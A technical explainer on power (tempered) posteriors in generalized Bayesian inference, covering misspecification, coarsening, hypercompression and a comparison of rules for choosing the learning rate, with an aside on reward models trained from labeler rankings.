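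*A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (Wu and Martin, 2020) illustrates this with the mean of a normal distribution. Suppose an analyst takes 100 measurements and assumes they have a standard deviation of 1 when it is really 2. With a flat prior, the posterior has a standard deviation of 1/√100 = 0.1, but the sample mean's true standard deviation is 0.2. The nominal 95% interval extends 0.196 to either side of the sample mean, slightly less than 0.2, so it contains the true mean only about 67% of the time. Taking 10,000 measurements would shrink both standard deviations tenfold and leave coverage at 67%.

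Here $V$ = 1 and $D$ = 4, so η = (1/2)² = 0.25. This doubles the posterior's standard deviation to 0.2 and restores 95% coverage. This correction works at any sample size, because a normal likelihood with standard deviation 1, raised to the power 0.25, is proportional to one with standard deviation 2, the true value. If the true standard deviation were 0.5, the uncorrected interval would cover the mean 99.99% of the time, and the power needed to correct it would be 4.

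A single power usually can't correct the interval widths for several parameters at once. Suppose the analyst estimates two unrelated means and assumes a standard deviation of 1 for both, but the true standard deviation is 2 for the first. Raising the likelihood to the power η = 0.25 corrects the first interval but makes the second twice as wide as it should be. Jewson describes alternatives that reshape the whole posterior to match the sandwich covariance, either by adjusting the curvature of the log-likelihood or by replacing the log-likelihood with a quadratic form built from its gradient.

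### Evidence counted more than once

Raising the likelihood to a power is also an exact correction when a data set contains every observation $m$ times and the analyst treats the copies as independent. The likelihood is then $L^m$ instead of $L$, and the power η = 1/m recovers $L$ for any model and any prior. Without the correction, ten copies of each observation make a nominal 95% interval too narrow by a factor of √10, and its coverage falls to about 46%.

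The rankings used to train InstructGPT are a less extreme case. One ranking of nine responses yields 36 comparisons, which overlap but aren't copies, so η = 1/36 would discount them too much. The sandwich formula gives the right discount in a simple case. Suppose all nine responses are equally good and every ranking is equally likely. The number of others that a given response beats then has a variance of (9² − 1)/12 ≈ 6.7. A model that treats its eight comparisons as independent coin flips implies a variance of 2. Dividing the implied variance by the actual one gives 0.3, and η = 0.3 corrects the uncertainty in every reward difference. For rankings of $K$ responses, the same calculation gives 3/(K + 1), which is 1 for a pair.

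In these examples, the power corrects an error that the analyst could describe and, in principle, fix in the model itself. Usually the analyst knows only that the model is wrong somewhere, and the more general arguments for using a power cover this case.

### A loss has no natural scale

*A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions* derives the Gibbs posterior, in which a loss replaces the negative log-likelihood, from a coherence requirement. Updating on one observation and then another should produce the same beliefs as updating on both together. Exponentials of losses satisfy this requirement because multiplying them adds the losses. The paper proves that coherence also requires measuring distance from the prior with KL divergence.

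Coherence doesn't determine the weight on the loss. Someone estimating a median might use the absolute error |θ − x| as the loss. The median minimizes the average loss whether the measurements are in meters or centimeters, but switching from meters to centimeters makes every loss 100 times larger, and the posterior becomes far narrower if the weight stays the same. The paper compares choosing the weight to a problem in health economics, where analysts have to put costs and health benefits on a common scale.

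A probability model avoids the problem because its probabilities must sum to one. For a normal model with standard deviation σ, the loss is $(\theta - x)^2$ with a weight of $1/(2\sigma^2)$, so the assumed noise sets the weight. An analyst who assumes σ = 1 uses a weight of 1/2. If σ is actually 2, the weight should be 1/8, which is again 0.25 times the weight used.

This argument is weaker for a misspecified likelihood than for an arbitrary loss. *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions* treats the log-likelihood as a fully specified loss even when the model is wrong, which leaves its weight at one. Wu and Martin take the same reasoning further. When the model is wrong, the target is the parameter that minimizes an expected loss, and multiplying that loss by a constant doesn't change the target. They therefore argue that a learning rate belongs in the posterior here too. The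 disagreement is over whether a log-likelihood keeps its natural scale when the model is wrong. The normal example supports Wu and Martin, because the natural scale gives 67% coverage there, but their argument doesn't determine what the learning rate should be.

### Conditioning on data near the observed data

Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, derive a specific power from an assumption about how wrong the model might be. They suppose that the recorded data are a slightly corrupted version of ideal data that follow the model exactly. Ordinary Bayesian inference wrongly conditions on the two datasets being identical. Miller and Dunson instead condition on them being close, meaning that the KL divergence between their empirical distributions is below some tolerance.

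Since nobody knows the right tolerance exactly, they give it an exponential distribution with mean 1/α. The resulting posterior is approximately a power posterior with

$$\eta = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + n}.$$

Sampling contributes uncertainty of order 1/n and corruption contributes uncertainty of order 1/α, so the data carry about as much information as a clean sample of size 1/(1/n + 1/α) = ηn. This effective sample size is close to n when n is much smaller than α, and it can never exceed α. The approximation has a firm derivation when there are finitely many possible outcomes, but Miller and Dunson describe its extension to other kinds of data as heuristic.

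Their example is an experiment with yes-or-no outcomes. The analyst gives a probability of one half to the hypothesis that both outcomes are equally likely, and spreads the other half evenly over all other success rates. If corruption might shift the observed share by about 0.02, then α = 1/(2 × 0.02²) = 1,250. Suppose the equal-chances hypothesis is true, but corruption moves the observed share to 51%. Their formulas then give these probabilities for the true hypothesis:

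| Trials | Power η | Effective trials | Ordinary posterior | Coarsened posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.93 | 93 | 89% | 88% |
| 10,000 | 0.11 | 1,111 | 92% | 96% |
| 100,000 | 0.012 | 1,235 | 1 in 2 million | 96% |

With few trials, the two posteriors agree because there is too little data to distinguish 51% from 50%. With many trials, a small recording error becomes overwhelming evidence against equal chances under the ordinary posterior. The coarsened posterior can still reject equal chances when the discrepancy is well beyond the tolerance. If the observed share were 56% after 100,000 trials, the coarsened posterior probability of equal chances would be about 0.4%.

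The same problem affects models that can grow with the data. Miller and Dunson generated data from two groups with skewed distributions, then fitted a mixture of normal distributions and inferred the number of components from the data. As the sample grew, the number of components kept rising under the ordinary posterior to capture the skew, but it settled at two under the coarsened posterior.

The analyst has to choose the tolerance, though, and the method discards useful information if the model is better than the analyst feared. The power also depends on $n$, so the method lacks the Gibbs posterior's coherence. With α = 1,250, a set of 2,500 trials analyzed together counts as 833 trials, while two batches of 1,250 analyzed separately count as 625 each, or 1,250 in total. A total of 833 makes sense if the same corruption affects both batches, and 1,250 makes sense if each batch has its own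 independent corruption.

### A regression that ordinary Bayes gets wrong

In the cases so far, the posterior has centered on the pseudo-true parameter. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, show that the posterior can fail to do so in a standard regression, even when the pseudo-true parameter is what the analyst wants.

A fair coin toss determines how each data point is generated. On heads, $x$ is drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and $y$ is normal noise around zero. On tails, the point is exactly (0, 0). The fitted models are polynomials of every degree from 0 to 50, and the posterior averages over the degrees. The true curve is the flat line $y$ = 0, which the simplest model contains and the prior gives substantial weight. The models are wrong only in assuming that the noise has the same variance at every $x$. The best available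 model is the flat line with half the variance of the noisy points, since the other half of the points have no noise.

With ordinary Bayes (η = 1), the average curve overfits and swings far from the flat line, though not as far as unpenalized least squares does. At a learning rate near 0.4, chosen by the SafeBayes procedure, the curve stays close to the truth. The points at the origin cause the overfitting, even though they lie exactly on the correct line. Ordinary Bayes does well when it sees only the 50 or so noisy points, or when the noise really is constant.

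Grünwald and van Ommen call the cause of this failure hypercompression. A Bayesian prediction averages the predictions of many curves. High-degree polynomials can all pass close to the origin, where half the data are, and spread out elsewhere, so their average makes confident predictions at $x$ = 0 and vague ones at other values. When the noise in the data disappears at the origin, this average predicts probabilities better than the best single model in the set, because each model assumes constant noise. Bayesian updating favors weights that predict probabilities well when the curves are averaged, so the posterior stays on these curves even though each one is bad individually.

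The name comes from data compression, where better probabilities give shorter codes. If the model and prior were right, the probability that the averaged prediction would beat a model drawn from the prior by $K$ nats of cumulative log score would be at most $e^{-K}$. In one of the paper's runs, the average beat the best model by more than 30 nats after about 90 points, which would have a probability below one in ten trillion if the model and prior were right. Yet the average curve, which someone would use to predict $y$, had a large squared error.

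Hypercompression requires that a mixture of models can be closer to the truth than any single model is. Grünwald and van Ommen call this bad misspecification, as opposed to the benign kind, where mixing doesn't help. A smaller η removes the advantage of mixing. To see why, they define a new set of distributions from the true density $f^*$ and the pseudo-true parameter $\tilde\theta$:

$$f^{(\eta)}(x,y\,|\,\theta) = f^*(x,y)\left(\frac{f(y|x,\theta)}{f(y|x,\tilde\theta)}\right)^{\eta}.$$

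If η is small enough, this expression integrates to at most one for every θ, so it can serve as a probability model. At $\theta = \tilde\theta$ the ratio is one and the model equals the true distribution. Applying Bayes' rule to this model gives the power posterior of the original model, because everything that doesn't depend on θ cancels. The power posterior is therefore an ordinary posterior for a correct model, and the usual convergence guarantees apply. An analyst can't write this model down, because it contains the unknown true distribution, but can compute the power posterior from the original likelihood and the prior.

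In the normal example, the integral is at most one for every θ exactly when η ≤ 0.25. So 0.25 is both the largest power that makes the reweighted model valid and the power that restores coverage, though the two match only in simple cases. With a power below 0.25, the posterior would still concentrate around the right mean, but its intervals would be too wide. In general, a smaller power also slows convergence by a factor of about 1/η.

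The regression was chosen to make ordinary Bayes fail, but Bayes recovered at very large sample sizes, and the paper acknowledges that it does not prove permanent failure. In a related experiment with only four relevant predictors, recovery took much longer when the models allowed 100 predictors than when they allowed 50. With a correct model, the extra predictors did almost no harm. The effect was smaller but still present when the easy points had a little noise of their own. The paper also cites Rianne de Heide, who found the same pattern in daily temperatures at Seattle's airport and in London air-pollution data. The case for raising the likelihood to a power is therefore strongest when a flexible model is fitted to a limited sample whose noise varies in a way the model ignores.

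### What a power leaves in place

A fixed power helps much less when data are plentiful. *Asymptotics for power posterior mean estimation* (Ray, Avella Medina and Rush, 2023) studies models with a fixed, small number of parameters and proves that, as the sample grows, the mean of the power posterior behaves like the maximum-likelihood estimate, whatever the power. It concludes that tempering can make the posterior's spread more robust, but not its mean. For prediction, *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (2024) shows that if the power η stays between two fixed positive limits, the predictions all converge to those of a single fitted parameter, even in a wrong model.

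This doesn't contradict Grünwald and van Ommen's polynomial regression, where the posterior ranged over models with up to 51 coefficients and had only about 50 noisy points to fit them. Large-sample theory describes the posterior after it has concentrated, and their example shows how long that can take.

A power η that shrinks as data accumulate can move the posterior's center, but only toward the prior. Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, found that the posterior mean stops matching the maximum-likelihood estimate once η falls to the order of $1/\sqrt{n}$, and that the posterior may no longer concentrate once η falls to the order of $1/n$. Miller and Dunson's power is of order $1/n$ for large $n$, so their posterior never becomes certain.

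With 10,000 measurements averaging 1, a normal model with standard deviation 1, and a standard normal prior, raising the likelihood to the power η gives a posterior mean of ηn/(ηn + 1). This is 0.9996 at η = 0.25. At η = 0.01, or $1/\sqrt{n}$, it is 0.990, a shift about as large as the standard error. At η = 0.0001, or $1/n$, it is 0.5. Whether the shift helps depends on whether the prior mean is closer to the truth than the sample mean is.

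Wu and Martin found this limit in a simulated medical problem. They used a logistic curve of the wrong shape to estimate the smallest improvement on a diagnostic scale that patients notice. When the curve was slightly wrong, coverage was reasonable at first but got worse as the sample grew, because the intervals narrowed around the wrong value. When it was more seriously wrong, all four methods they tried for choosing a power did poorly. They reached 95% coverage with a Gibbs posterior whose loss counted misclassified patients and whose learning rate was calibrated for coverage. That loss has its minimum at the threshold they wanted to estimate, so replacing the logistic likelihood with it made the posterior concentrate around the right value.

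The same problem arises with the labelers who favor long answers. After 10,000 comparisons at η = 1, the correct reward gap of zero is about 39 standard deviations from the posterior's center of 0.85. At η = 0.25 it is still 19 away. For the 95% interval to reach zero, η would have to fall to about 0.0025, which makes 10,000 comparisons count as 25. That power would discount every other comparison just as heavily, including the unbiased ones. The interval would still be centered on 0.85, so a policy tuned on that center would give long answers the same advantage as before.

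## What rules do statisticians use to choose the power?

The best power depends on the true distribution of the data. If an analyst assumes a standard deviation of 1 when it is really 2, a power of η = 0.25 restores coverage, but an analyst who knew the true standard deviation would correct the model instead. Statisticians have therefore proposed rules that estimate the power from the data. These rules have different targets, and even in this small example the powers they produce range from about 0.003 to 1.

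Grünwald and van Ommen show why treating η as another unknown and choosing the value with the highest marginal likelihood does not work. The marginal likelihood measures how well the model predicts each data point from the earlier ones when every prediction averages over the posterior. In their polynomial regression, averaging over bad curves produces good probabilities, so the marginal likelihood tends to be highest at a power close to 1. In their ridge regression, where 1/η is equivalent to the weight of the penalty on large coefficients, this method made the penalty much too weak.

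### Scoring each prediction before averaging

Grünwald and van Ommen's own rule, SafeBayes, makes one change to this criterion. It averages the log losses of the individual parameter values, where the marginal likelihood takes the log loss of their averaged prediction:

$$\hat\eta = \arg\min_{\eta}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p_\eta(\cdot\,|\,\text{first } i-1 \text{ points})}\big[-\log f(y_i\,|\,x_i,\theta)\big].$$

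Suppose the posterior is split evenly between two curves, and the next outcome has probability 0.9 under one and 0.1 under the other. The averaged prediction is 0.5, which has a log loss of 0.69, while the average of the two separate losses is 1.20. If both curves gave the outcome a probability of 0.5, both scores would be 0.69. SafeBayes therefore penalizes a posterior that predicts well only by mixing curves that disagree.

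The algorithm has four steps:

1. List candidate powers, starting at 1 and shrinking by a constant factor.
2. For each power, go through the data in order and compute the power posterior from the points before the current one.
3. Add up the posterior-expected log loss on each current point.
4. Choose the power with the smallest total, or the largest such power if there is a tie.

This requires $n$ posteriors for each candidate power. Ten powers and 10,000 data points would take 100,000 posteriors, which is manageable when the posterior has an exact formula but not when each one takes an hour of sampling. A variant scores only the posterior mean of the parameters. In a regression with fixed noise variance, this amounts to adding up squared prediction errors, much like leave-one-out cross-validation.

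SafeBayes does not target coverage. In the normal example with a flat prior, the posterior mean after $i$ measurements is the sample mean, whatever the power η. The expected loss on the next measurement is then a term that doesn't involve η, plus 1/(2iη). This loss always falls as the power rises, so SafeBayes chooses 1, the top of its range, even though coverage requires 0.25. In the polynomial regression, however, lowering the power changes the fitted curve, because the prior favors simple curves.

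### Matching the information in the data

A second approach sets the power by matching expected information gain. Holmes and Walker (2017), in *Assigning a value to a power likelihood in a general Bayesian model*, compare two imaginary experiments that each yield a single observation. In one, the observation comes from the model at its pseudo-true parameter $\theta_0$, and the analyst uses ordinary Bayes. In the other, it comes from the real distribution, and the analyst raises the likelihood to the power η. They argue that η should be set so that the analyst expects to learn the same amount about $\theta_0$ from both.

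They measure what an observation $x$ teaches by the squared slope of its log-likelihood, averaged over the prior:

$$\Delta(x) = \int p(\theta)\,\big\|\nabla_\theta \log f(x\,|\,\theta)\big\|^2\,d\theta.$$

Raising the likelihood to the power η multiplies the slope by η and the information by η². Equating the two experiments gives

$$\eta = \left(\frac{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim f(\cdot|\theta_0)}[\Delta(x)]}{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{truth}}[\Delta(x)]}\right)^{1/2}.$$

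In practice, the analyst replaces $\theta_0$ with the maximum-likelihood estimate and the expectation under the true distribution with an average over the observed data. The rule requires a proper prior and the gradient of the log-likelihood, but no posterior sampling. The resulting power can exceed 1 if the data vary less than the model implies.

Holmes and Walker's main illustration is a Poisson model, which assumes that counts have equal mean and variance. They simulated 1,000 counts with a mean of 3.33 and a variance of 14.44, and used a gamma prior with mean 3 and variance 3. The formula then gives η ≈ 0.68. But the power that restores coverage is the assumed variance divided by the actual variance, 3.33/14.44, or about 0.23.

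The normal example shows the reason for the difference. Let $m$ be the average squared distance between the true mean and a draw from the prior. The formula becomes $\eta = \sqrt{(1+m)/(4+m)}$, which is 0.5 when the prior puts all its mass on the true mean, 0.63 at $m = 1$ and 0.99 at $m = 100$. With a vague prior, most of the expected information comes from ruling out distant parameter values, which the noise in the data hardly affects. Because $\eta$ never falls as low as 0.25, this rule is a poor choice for getting correct intervals, especially with a vague prior.

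Lyddon, Holmes and Walker (2017), in *General Bayesian Updating and the Loss-Likelihood Bootstrap*, match the spread of the posterior instead. A bootstrap estimates how much a result would vary across data sets by repeatedly perturbing the one available. Theirs has three steps:

1. Draw random weights for the $n$ observations from a Dirichlet distribution, which here makes every way of dividing the total weight equally likely.
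2. Find the parameter that minimizes the weighted loss.
3. Repeat many times and record the spread of the results.

For large samples, the covariance of these results is the sandwich covariance, $V^{-1}DV^{-1}/n$, with $V$ and $D$ now computed from the loss, while the Gibbs posterior has covariance $V^{-1}/(\eta n)$. One number can't make two matrices equal, so Lyddon and colleagues match the traces of their inverses, which gives

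$$\eta = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(V D^{-1} V)}{\operatorname{tr}(V)}.$$

An analyst can estimate both matrices at the best-fitting parameter, so the rule doesn't require running the bootstrap. It takes one fit, a set of derivatives and the inversion of a matrix with one row per parameter. With a single parameter, the formula reduces to V/D, the power that restores coverage. Unlike Holmes and Walker's rule, it works for losses that don't come from a probability model. If the loss is a correct negative log-likelihood multiplied by an unknown constant, the rule gives the power that cancels the constant.

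With several parameters, the trace formula sets a single power that may be too high for some and too low for others. Suppose a model assumes that two unrelated means each have a standard deviation of 1, but the real standard deviations are 2 and 1. The formula gives η = (0.25 + 1)/2 = 0.625, at which nominal 95% intervals cover the first mean about 79% of the time and the second about 99%. η also depends on the units. If the analyst records the first quantity in meters and the second in centimeters, the second barely contributes to either trace, and η falls to 0.25. Lyddon and colleagues chose the trace mainly because it is simple to compute. They mention the determinant as another natural choice, and it would give 0.5 in either set of units.

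The information-matching rules require derivatives, which some losses lack. Lyddon and colleagues had to smooth a sharp corner in the loss of a support vector machine, a type of classifier, before they could apply their formula. Wu and Martin could not use either rule for the loss that counts misclassified patients, because that loss jumps from one value to another.

### Adjusting the power until the intervals are right

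An analyst who cares about coverage can also target it directly. Syring and Martin (2015), in *Calibrating general posterior credible regions*, estimate coverage with a bootstrap and move the power until the estimate reaches the desired level. For 95% intervals the algorithm is:

1. Create perhaps 200 bootstrap data sets by sampling $n$ observations with replacement from the original data, and pick a starting power.
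2. Compute the 95% credible interval at the current power for each bootstrap data set.
3. Find the share ĉ of those intervals that contain the estimate from the original data, which stands in for the pseudo-true parameter.
4. Update the power and return to step 2, stopping when ĉ is close enough to 0.95.

The update is

$$\eta_{t+1} = \eta_t + k_t\,(\hat c - 0.95), \qquad k_t = (t+1)^{-0.51}.$$

If the intervals contain the estimate too often, they are too wide, and the power goes up. The shrinking step size $k_t$ lets the power settle despite the randomness in ĉ. In the normal example, it settles near 0.25 whatever level the analyst chooses, because the same power corrects both 90% and 95% intervals.

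The rule needs no derivatives and accounts for the prior at the actual sample size. But every update requires a new posterior for every bootstrap data set, so 20 updates with 200 data sets require 4,000 posteriors. In a quantile regression with 100 data points, Syring and Martin's parallel code finished in under five seconds. For a model that takes an hour to fit, 4,000 posteriors would take more than five months of computing.

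In one of their examples, an approximate likelihood counts evidence more than once. The data come from a random curve whose values at nearby points are correlated. To save computation, the likelihood treats all pairs of observations as independent, which makes the posterior far too narrow. Calibration gave η = 0.015. The corrected posterior matched the exact one for the curve's mean but was somewhat too wide for its variance, because a single power can't correct the posterior's shape.

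The bootstrap data sets must reproduce the dependence in the real data. Resampling individual comparisons would break up labelers' rankings and hide the overcounting, so an analyst should resample whole rankings. The bootstrap also treats the original estimate as the truth, so it cannot reveal an error that affects the whole data set.

Sugasawa (2026), in *Fast Calibration of Generalized Posteriors via Dirichlet Reweighting*, removes most of the cost. The method perturbs the data with the random Dirichlet weights that Lyddon and colleagues used, and it recycles one set of posterior draws for many perturbations and powers:

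1. Sample from the posterior once, at the smallest candidate power $\eta_0$.
2. For a candidate power η and random weights $w_1,\dots,w_n$, multiply the importance of each draw θ by $\exp\{-\sum_i(\eta w_i - \eta_0)\,\ell(\theta; y_i)\}$. The reweighted draws approximate the posterior for the perturbed data.
3. Check whether the posterior mean from the original data lies in the central 95% of the reweighted draws, and repeat with new weights to estimate coverage.
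4. Move up the list of powers until coverage falls clearly below 95%, then choose the power whose coverage was closest.

If only a few draws carry most of the weight, the approximation is poor. The algorithm tracks this with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted draws that would be about as informative, and draws a new sample when this number drops too low.

Sugasawa tested the method on a support vector machine fitted to heart-disease records for 462 people. With 500 perturbations, it took 12 seconds, compared with about three hours for the original calibration algorithm, and both gave η = 0.25. In a quantile regression with 100 data points and 200 perturbations, the method took 1.1 seconds and gave an average power of 1.49, while the original algorithm took 53.5 seconds and gave 1.60. The method's justification is heuristic and relies on large-sample approximations.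 With several parameters, the method calibrates their average coverage, so intervals that are too wide for one parameter can offset intervals that are too narrow for another.

The saving makes it practical to give different groups of data different powers. Sugasawa simulated 20 groups of 15 observations, with up to 30% outliers in a group. Separate powers for each group were unstable because 15 observations are too few to estimate a power reliably, so the method shrinks each estimate toward a common value, and shrinks noisier estimates more. With a single power for all groups, coverage was 99.3% in the cleanest quarter of groups and 96.2% in the most contaminated quarter. With the adjusted group powers, coverage was 96.8% and 94.2%, and the intervals were about 15% shorter overall. Groups of labelers with unequal noise would present a similar problem.

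### Testing the posterior on other data

A more familiar way to choose a setting is to try it on data the model hasn't seen. Lee, Liu and Nicholls (2025), in *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference*, split the data into a training set $x$ and a calibration set $y_1,\dots,y_J$. They define one loss for estimating parameters and another for making predictions:

$$L_{\text{estimate}}(\eta) = -\log\int p_\eta(\theta\,|\,x)\prod_{j=1}^{J} f(y_j|\theta)\,d\theta, \qquad L_{\text{predict}}(\eta) = -\sum_{j=1}^{J}\log\int p_\eta(\theta\,|\,x)\,f(y_j|\theta)\,d\theta.$$

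In the estimation loss, a single θ must account for all the held-out points. As $J$ grows, only parameters near the pseudo-true value can do this, so the loss is lowest at the power that gives this value the highest posterior density. The prediction loss averages over θ separately for each held-out point, so it is lowest at the power that best predicts one new observation.

The best power can depend heavily on the choice of loss. In the normal example with 100 measurements and a flat prior, suppose the training mean misses the true mean by 0.2, which is one standard error. With plenty of held-out data, the estimation loss is smallest at η = 1/(100 × 0.2²) = 0.25. The predictive distribution for a new measurement has variance 1 + 1/(100η), while the held-out measurements vary around the training mean with variance 4.04. The prediction loss is smallest when these variances are equal, at η ≈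 0.003. At that power the posterior for the mean is far too wide, but the extra width makes up for the model's underestimate of the noise in the measurements.

The estimation loss also depends on the error in this particular training set. If the training mean is off by 0.1, the best power is 1, and if it is off by 0.4, the best power is about 0.06. Syring and Martin's rule, by contrast, is designed to choose a power that works on average over repeated data sets.

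Lee and colleagues then place a prior on η and multiply it by the exponential of the negative loss, which yields a posterior for the power. This posterior shows how much can be learned about η from the calibration data, and the same procedure can set other adjustable parts of the loss at the same time. With one or two such settings, the analyst has to compute a posterior for each point on a grid. The analyst also can't use the calibration data for training.

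Held-out comparisons from the same labelers can't expose the labelers' biases because they share them, but calibration data from a better source might. Lee and colleagues note that their estimation rule has the same formula as a method for using an older data set, such as a drug trial in adults, to help analyze a new one, such as a trial in children. Earlier work on that method found that, if the two sets' true parameters differ, the power η tends to zero as both sets grow, so in that setting η measures whether the old data are relevant.

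Some models are too slow for most of these rules. Zafar and Nicholls (2024), in *Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks*, faced this with a model of how the meanings of words change over time. A posterior predictive check simulates new data from a fitted model and looks for differences from the real data. Their version runs as follows for each candidate power:

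1. Draw parameters from the power posterior, and simulate a complete data set from each draw.
2. Compute the log-likelihood of each simulated data set under the parameters that produced it.
3. Compute the log-likelihood of the real data at the posterior mean.
4. Reject the power if fewer than 10% of the simulated values fall below the real one.

One rule is to choose the lowest power at which the real data do not fit unusually badly. A model that overfits gives the real data an unusually high log-likelihood, and lowering the power reduces it. The rule needs only one posterior per power and no held-out data. In all the examples studied, the chosen power predicted better than ordinary Bayes.

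Zafar and Nicholls call the work exploratory and offer no theoretical guarantee. They chose the 10% threshold because it worked on their data, and they say it is easy to construct cases where the rule fails. The normal example is one such case. The squared deviations of 100 real measurements add up to about 400, while those of simulated data sets add up to about 100, give or take 14, so the real data fit too badly for any power to pass.

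### Bounding the loss on new data

Statisticians can use PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") to choose a power without assuming that any probability model is right. The theory gives upper bounds on the loss that a randomly drawn parameter will incur on new data. Grünwald and van Ommen credit this field with much of the early work on the Gibbs posterior.

Suppose the loss always lies between 0 and 1. Let $r_n(\theta)$ be the average loss on $n$ independent observations and $R(\theta)$ the expected loss on a new one. For a parameter fixed in advance, a standard inequality due to Hoeffding gives

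$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda(R(\theta)-r_n(\theta))}\big] \le e^{\lambda^2/(8n)}$$

for any λ > 0. The next step is to average over a prior that doesn't depend on the data. Replacing the prior with another distribution $q$ adds a KL term, and the result is a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every $q$ at once, including a $q$ chosen after seeing the data:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q}[R(\theta)] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q}[r_n(\theta)] + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\text{prior}) + \log(1/\delta)}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda}{8n}.$$

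For a fixed λ, only the average loss and the KL term in the bound depend on $q$. The Gibbs posterior minimizes their sum, so the best $q$ is proportional to the prior times $e^{-\lambda r_n(\theta)}$. Because $r_n$ is an average, the learning rate on the total loss is η = λ/n. This $q$ is a decision posterior in the sense of McAlinn and Takanashi, since the bound concerns the loss from acting on a random draw.

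The bound also indicates how large λ should be. Write $K$ for KL(q‖prior) + log(1/δ). A small λ inflates the term K/λ, and a large one inflates λ/(8n). Their sum is smallest at

$$\lambda = \sqrt{8nK}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \eta = \sqrt{\frac{8K}{n}},$$

where it equals $\sqrt{K/(2n)}$. With a KL divergence of 10 nats and δ = 0.05, $K$ is about 13. For 100 observations, λ is about 102 and η about 1.02, and the bound exceeds the average training loss by 0.25. For 10,000 observations, λ is about 1,020 and η about 0.10, and the excess is 0.025. Quadrupling $K$ doubles the best λ, so data that justify a larger move away from the prior also justify a larger power.

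This formula is circular because $K$ depends on $q$, which depends on λ. The bound also requires a λ fixed before seeing the data. The usual remedy is to list $m$ values of λ in advance and replace δ with δ/m, so that the bound holds for all of them at once and the analyst can pick the best. A list of 100 values adds only log 100 ≈ 4.6 to $K$.

For a fixed $K$, the best power shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, even if the model is correct and ordinary Bayes would use a power of 1. The bound has to hold for any bounded loss and any distribution of the data, so it can't rely on the model being good. The log loss generally has no upper limit, but for comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model, the bound applies if the analyst caps the reward gap. With gaps between −4 and 4, the loss varies over a range of exactly 4, which divides the best power by 4. With 10,000 comparisons and the same $K$,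 the best power would be about 0.026.

The proof uses independence to split the expectation of $e^{\lambda(R-r_n)}$ into $n$ factors. It therefore doesn't apply to the 36 comparisons from a single ranking, to several judgments that share one labeler's habits, or to data collection in which earlier answers determine what labelers see next. For rankings, the proof does apply if each complete ranking is treated as one observation, with its average loss, and different rankings are independent. The new observation must also come from the same distribution as the old ones. A bound fitted to labelers who favor long answers therefore limits only the error in predicting those labelers. Similarly, a bound fitted to the reference model's responses doesn't cover the tuned model's responses.

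### Targets and costs compared

The last column lists the power each rule gives for the normal example with 100 measurements and a nearly flat prior. The values for the held-out rules assume plenty of calibration data and a training mean that is off by one standard error.

| Rule | Target | Needs | Cost | Power chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeBayes | Low expected log loss on the next point | Likelihood and prior | n posteriors per power | 1 |
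| Information gain | Same expected learning as under a correct model | Gradients, proper prior | One fit | Near 1 |
| Bootstrap spread | Posterior as wide as the bootstrap | First and second derivatives | One fit, one matrix inverse | 0.25 |
| Coverage calibration | Nominal coverage | Independent units to resample | Hundreds of posteriors per power | 0.25 |
| Dirichlet reweighting | Nominal coverage, averaged over parameters | Loss of each observation | A few posteriors in total | 0.25 |
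| Held-out estimation | High density at the pseudo-true parameter | Calibration data | One posterior per power | 0.25 |
| Held-out prediction | Good predictions of single points | Calibration data | One posterior per power | 0.003 |
| Predictive check | Real data that fit about as well as simulated data | Ability to simulate data | One posterior per power | None passes |
| PAC-Bayes | Lowest bound on expected loss | Bounded loss, independent data | One posterior per λ | Not applicable (unbounded loss) |

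## How well do those rules work?

Wu and Martin tested four of the rules on the same simulated data: SafeBayes, Holmes and Walker's information matching, Lyddon and colleagues' bootstrap matching, and Syring and Martin's coverage calibration. They judged the rules mainly by whether nominal 95% intervals had 95% coverage. This favors coverage calibration, which targets coverage directly and which Martin helped invent. The comparison still shows how far the other rules fall short of 95% coverage, and where calibration fails too.

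### Four rules on the same data

The first test used the normal model with the wrong standard deviation and 1,000 data sets for each setting. All four rules did well when the assumed standard deviation was close to the true one. As the gap widened, coverage fell quickly under SafeBayes and information matching but stayed at 95% under bootstrap matching and coverage calibration.

The second test was a linear regression with four predictors. The model assumes that the noise has constant variance, but in the simulated data the noise depended on the first predictor. The standard deviation was 1 for the highest 5% of that predictor's values in every version. For the middle 90% and the lowest 5%, it was 0.5 and 0.25 in the mild version, 0.25 and 0.05 in the medium version, and 0.1 and 0.01 in the severe version. Wu and Martin simulated 1,000 data sets at each severity for samples of 100, 200 and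 400. The table gives the coverage of the joint 95% region for the four coefficients, with the average power in parentheses.

| Rule | Mild, n = 100 | Medium, n = 100 | Severe, n = 100 | Severe, n = 200 | Severe, n = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage calibration | 95% (0.95) | 95% (0.79) | 98% (0.54) | 95% (0.53) | 95% (0.53) |
| SafeBayes | 94% (0.92) | 90% (0.90) | 87% (0.75) | 86% (0.76) | 84% (0.78) |
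| Information matching | 93% (1.00) | 89% (0.98) | 80% (0.94) | 79% (0.91) | 81% (0.89) |
| Bootstrap matching | 89% (1.18) | 76% (1.33) | 38% (2.45) | 53% (1.74) | 69% (1.25) |

Only coverage calibration still worked well in the severe case. Bootstrap matching had been just as good in the normal model, but here it did worst, making the posterior narrower when it should have made it wider. This is probably because its formula inverts an estimated matrix, and in a sample of 100 from the severe case, that estimate depends heavily on about five very noisy points. Bootstrap matching improved as the sample grew, but its coverage was still only 69% at 400.

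The calibrated power of 0.53 is a compromise between the coefficients. The noisiest points have extreme values of the first predictor, so they mostly affect the first coefficient. If we ignore the slight correlation between predictors, large-sample theory gives a correct power of about 0.26 for that coefficient and 1 for the other three. At 0.53, the joint region has the right coverage, but separate 95% intervals would cover the first coefficient about 83% of the time and each of the others about 99%.

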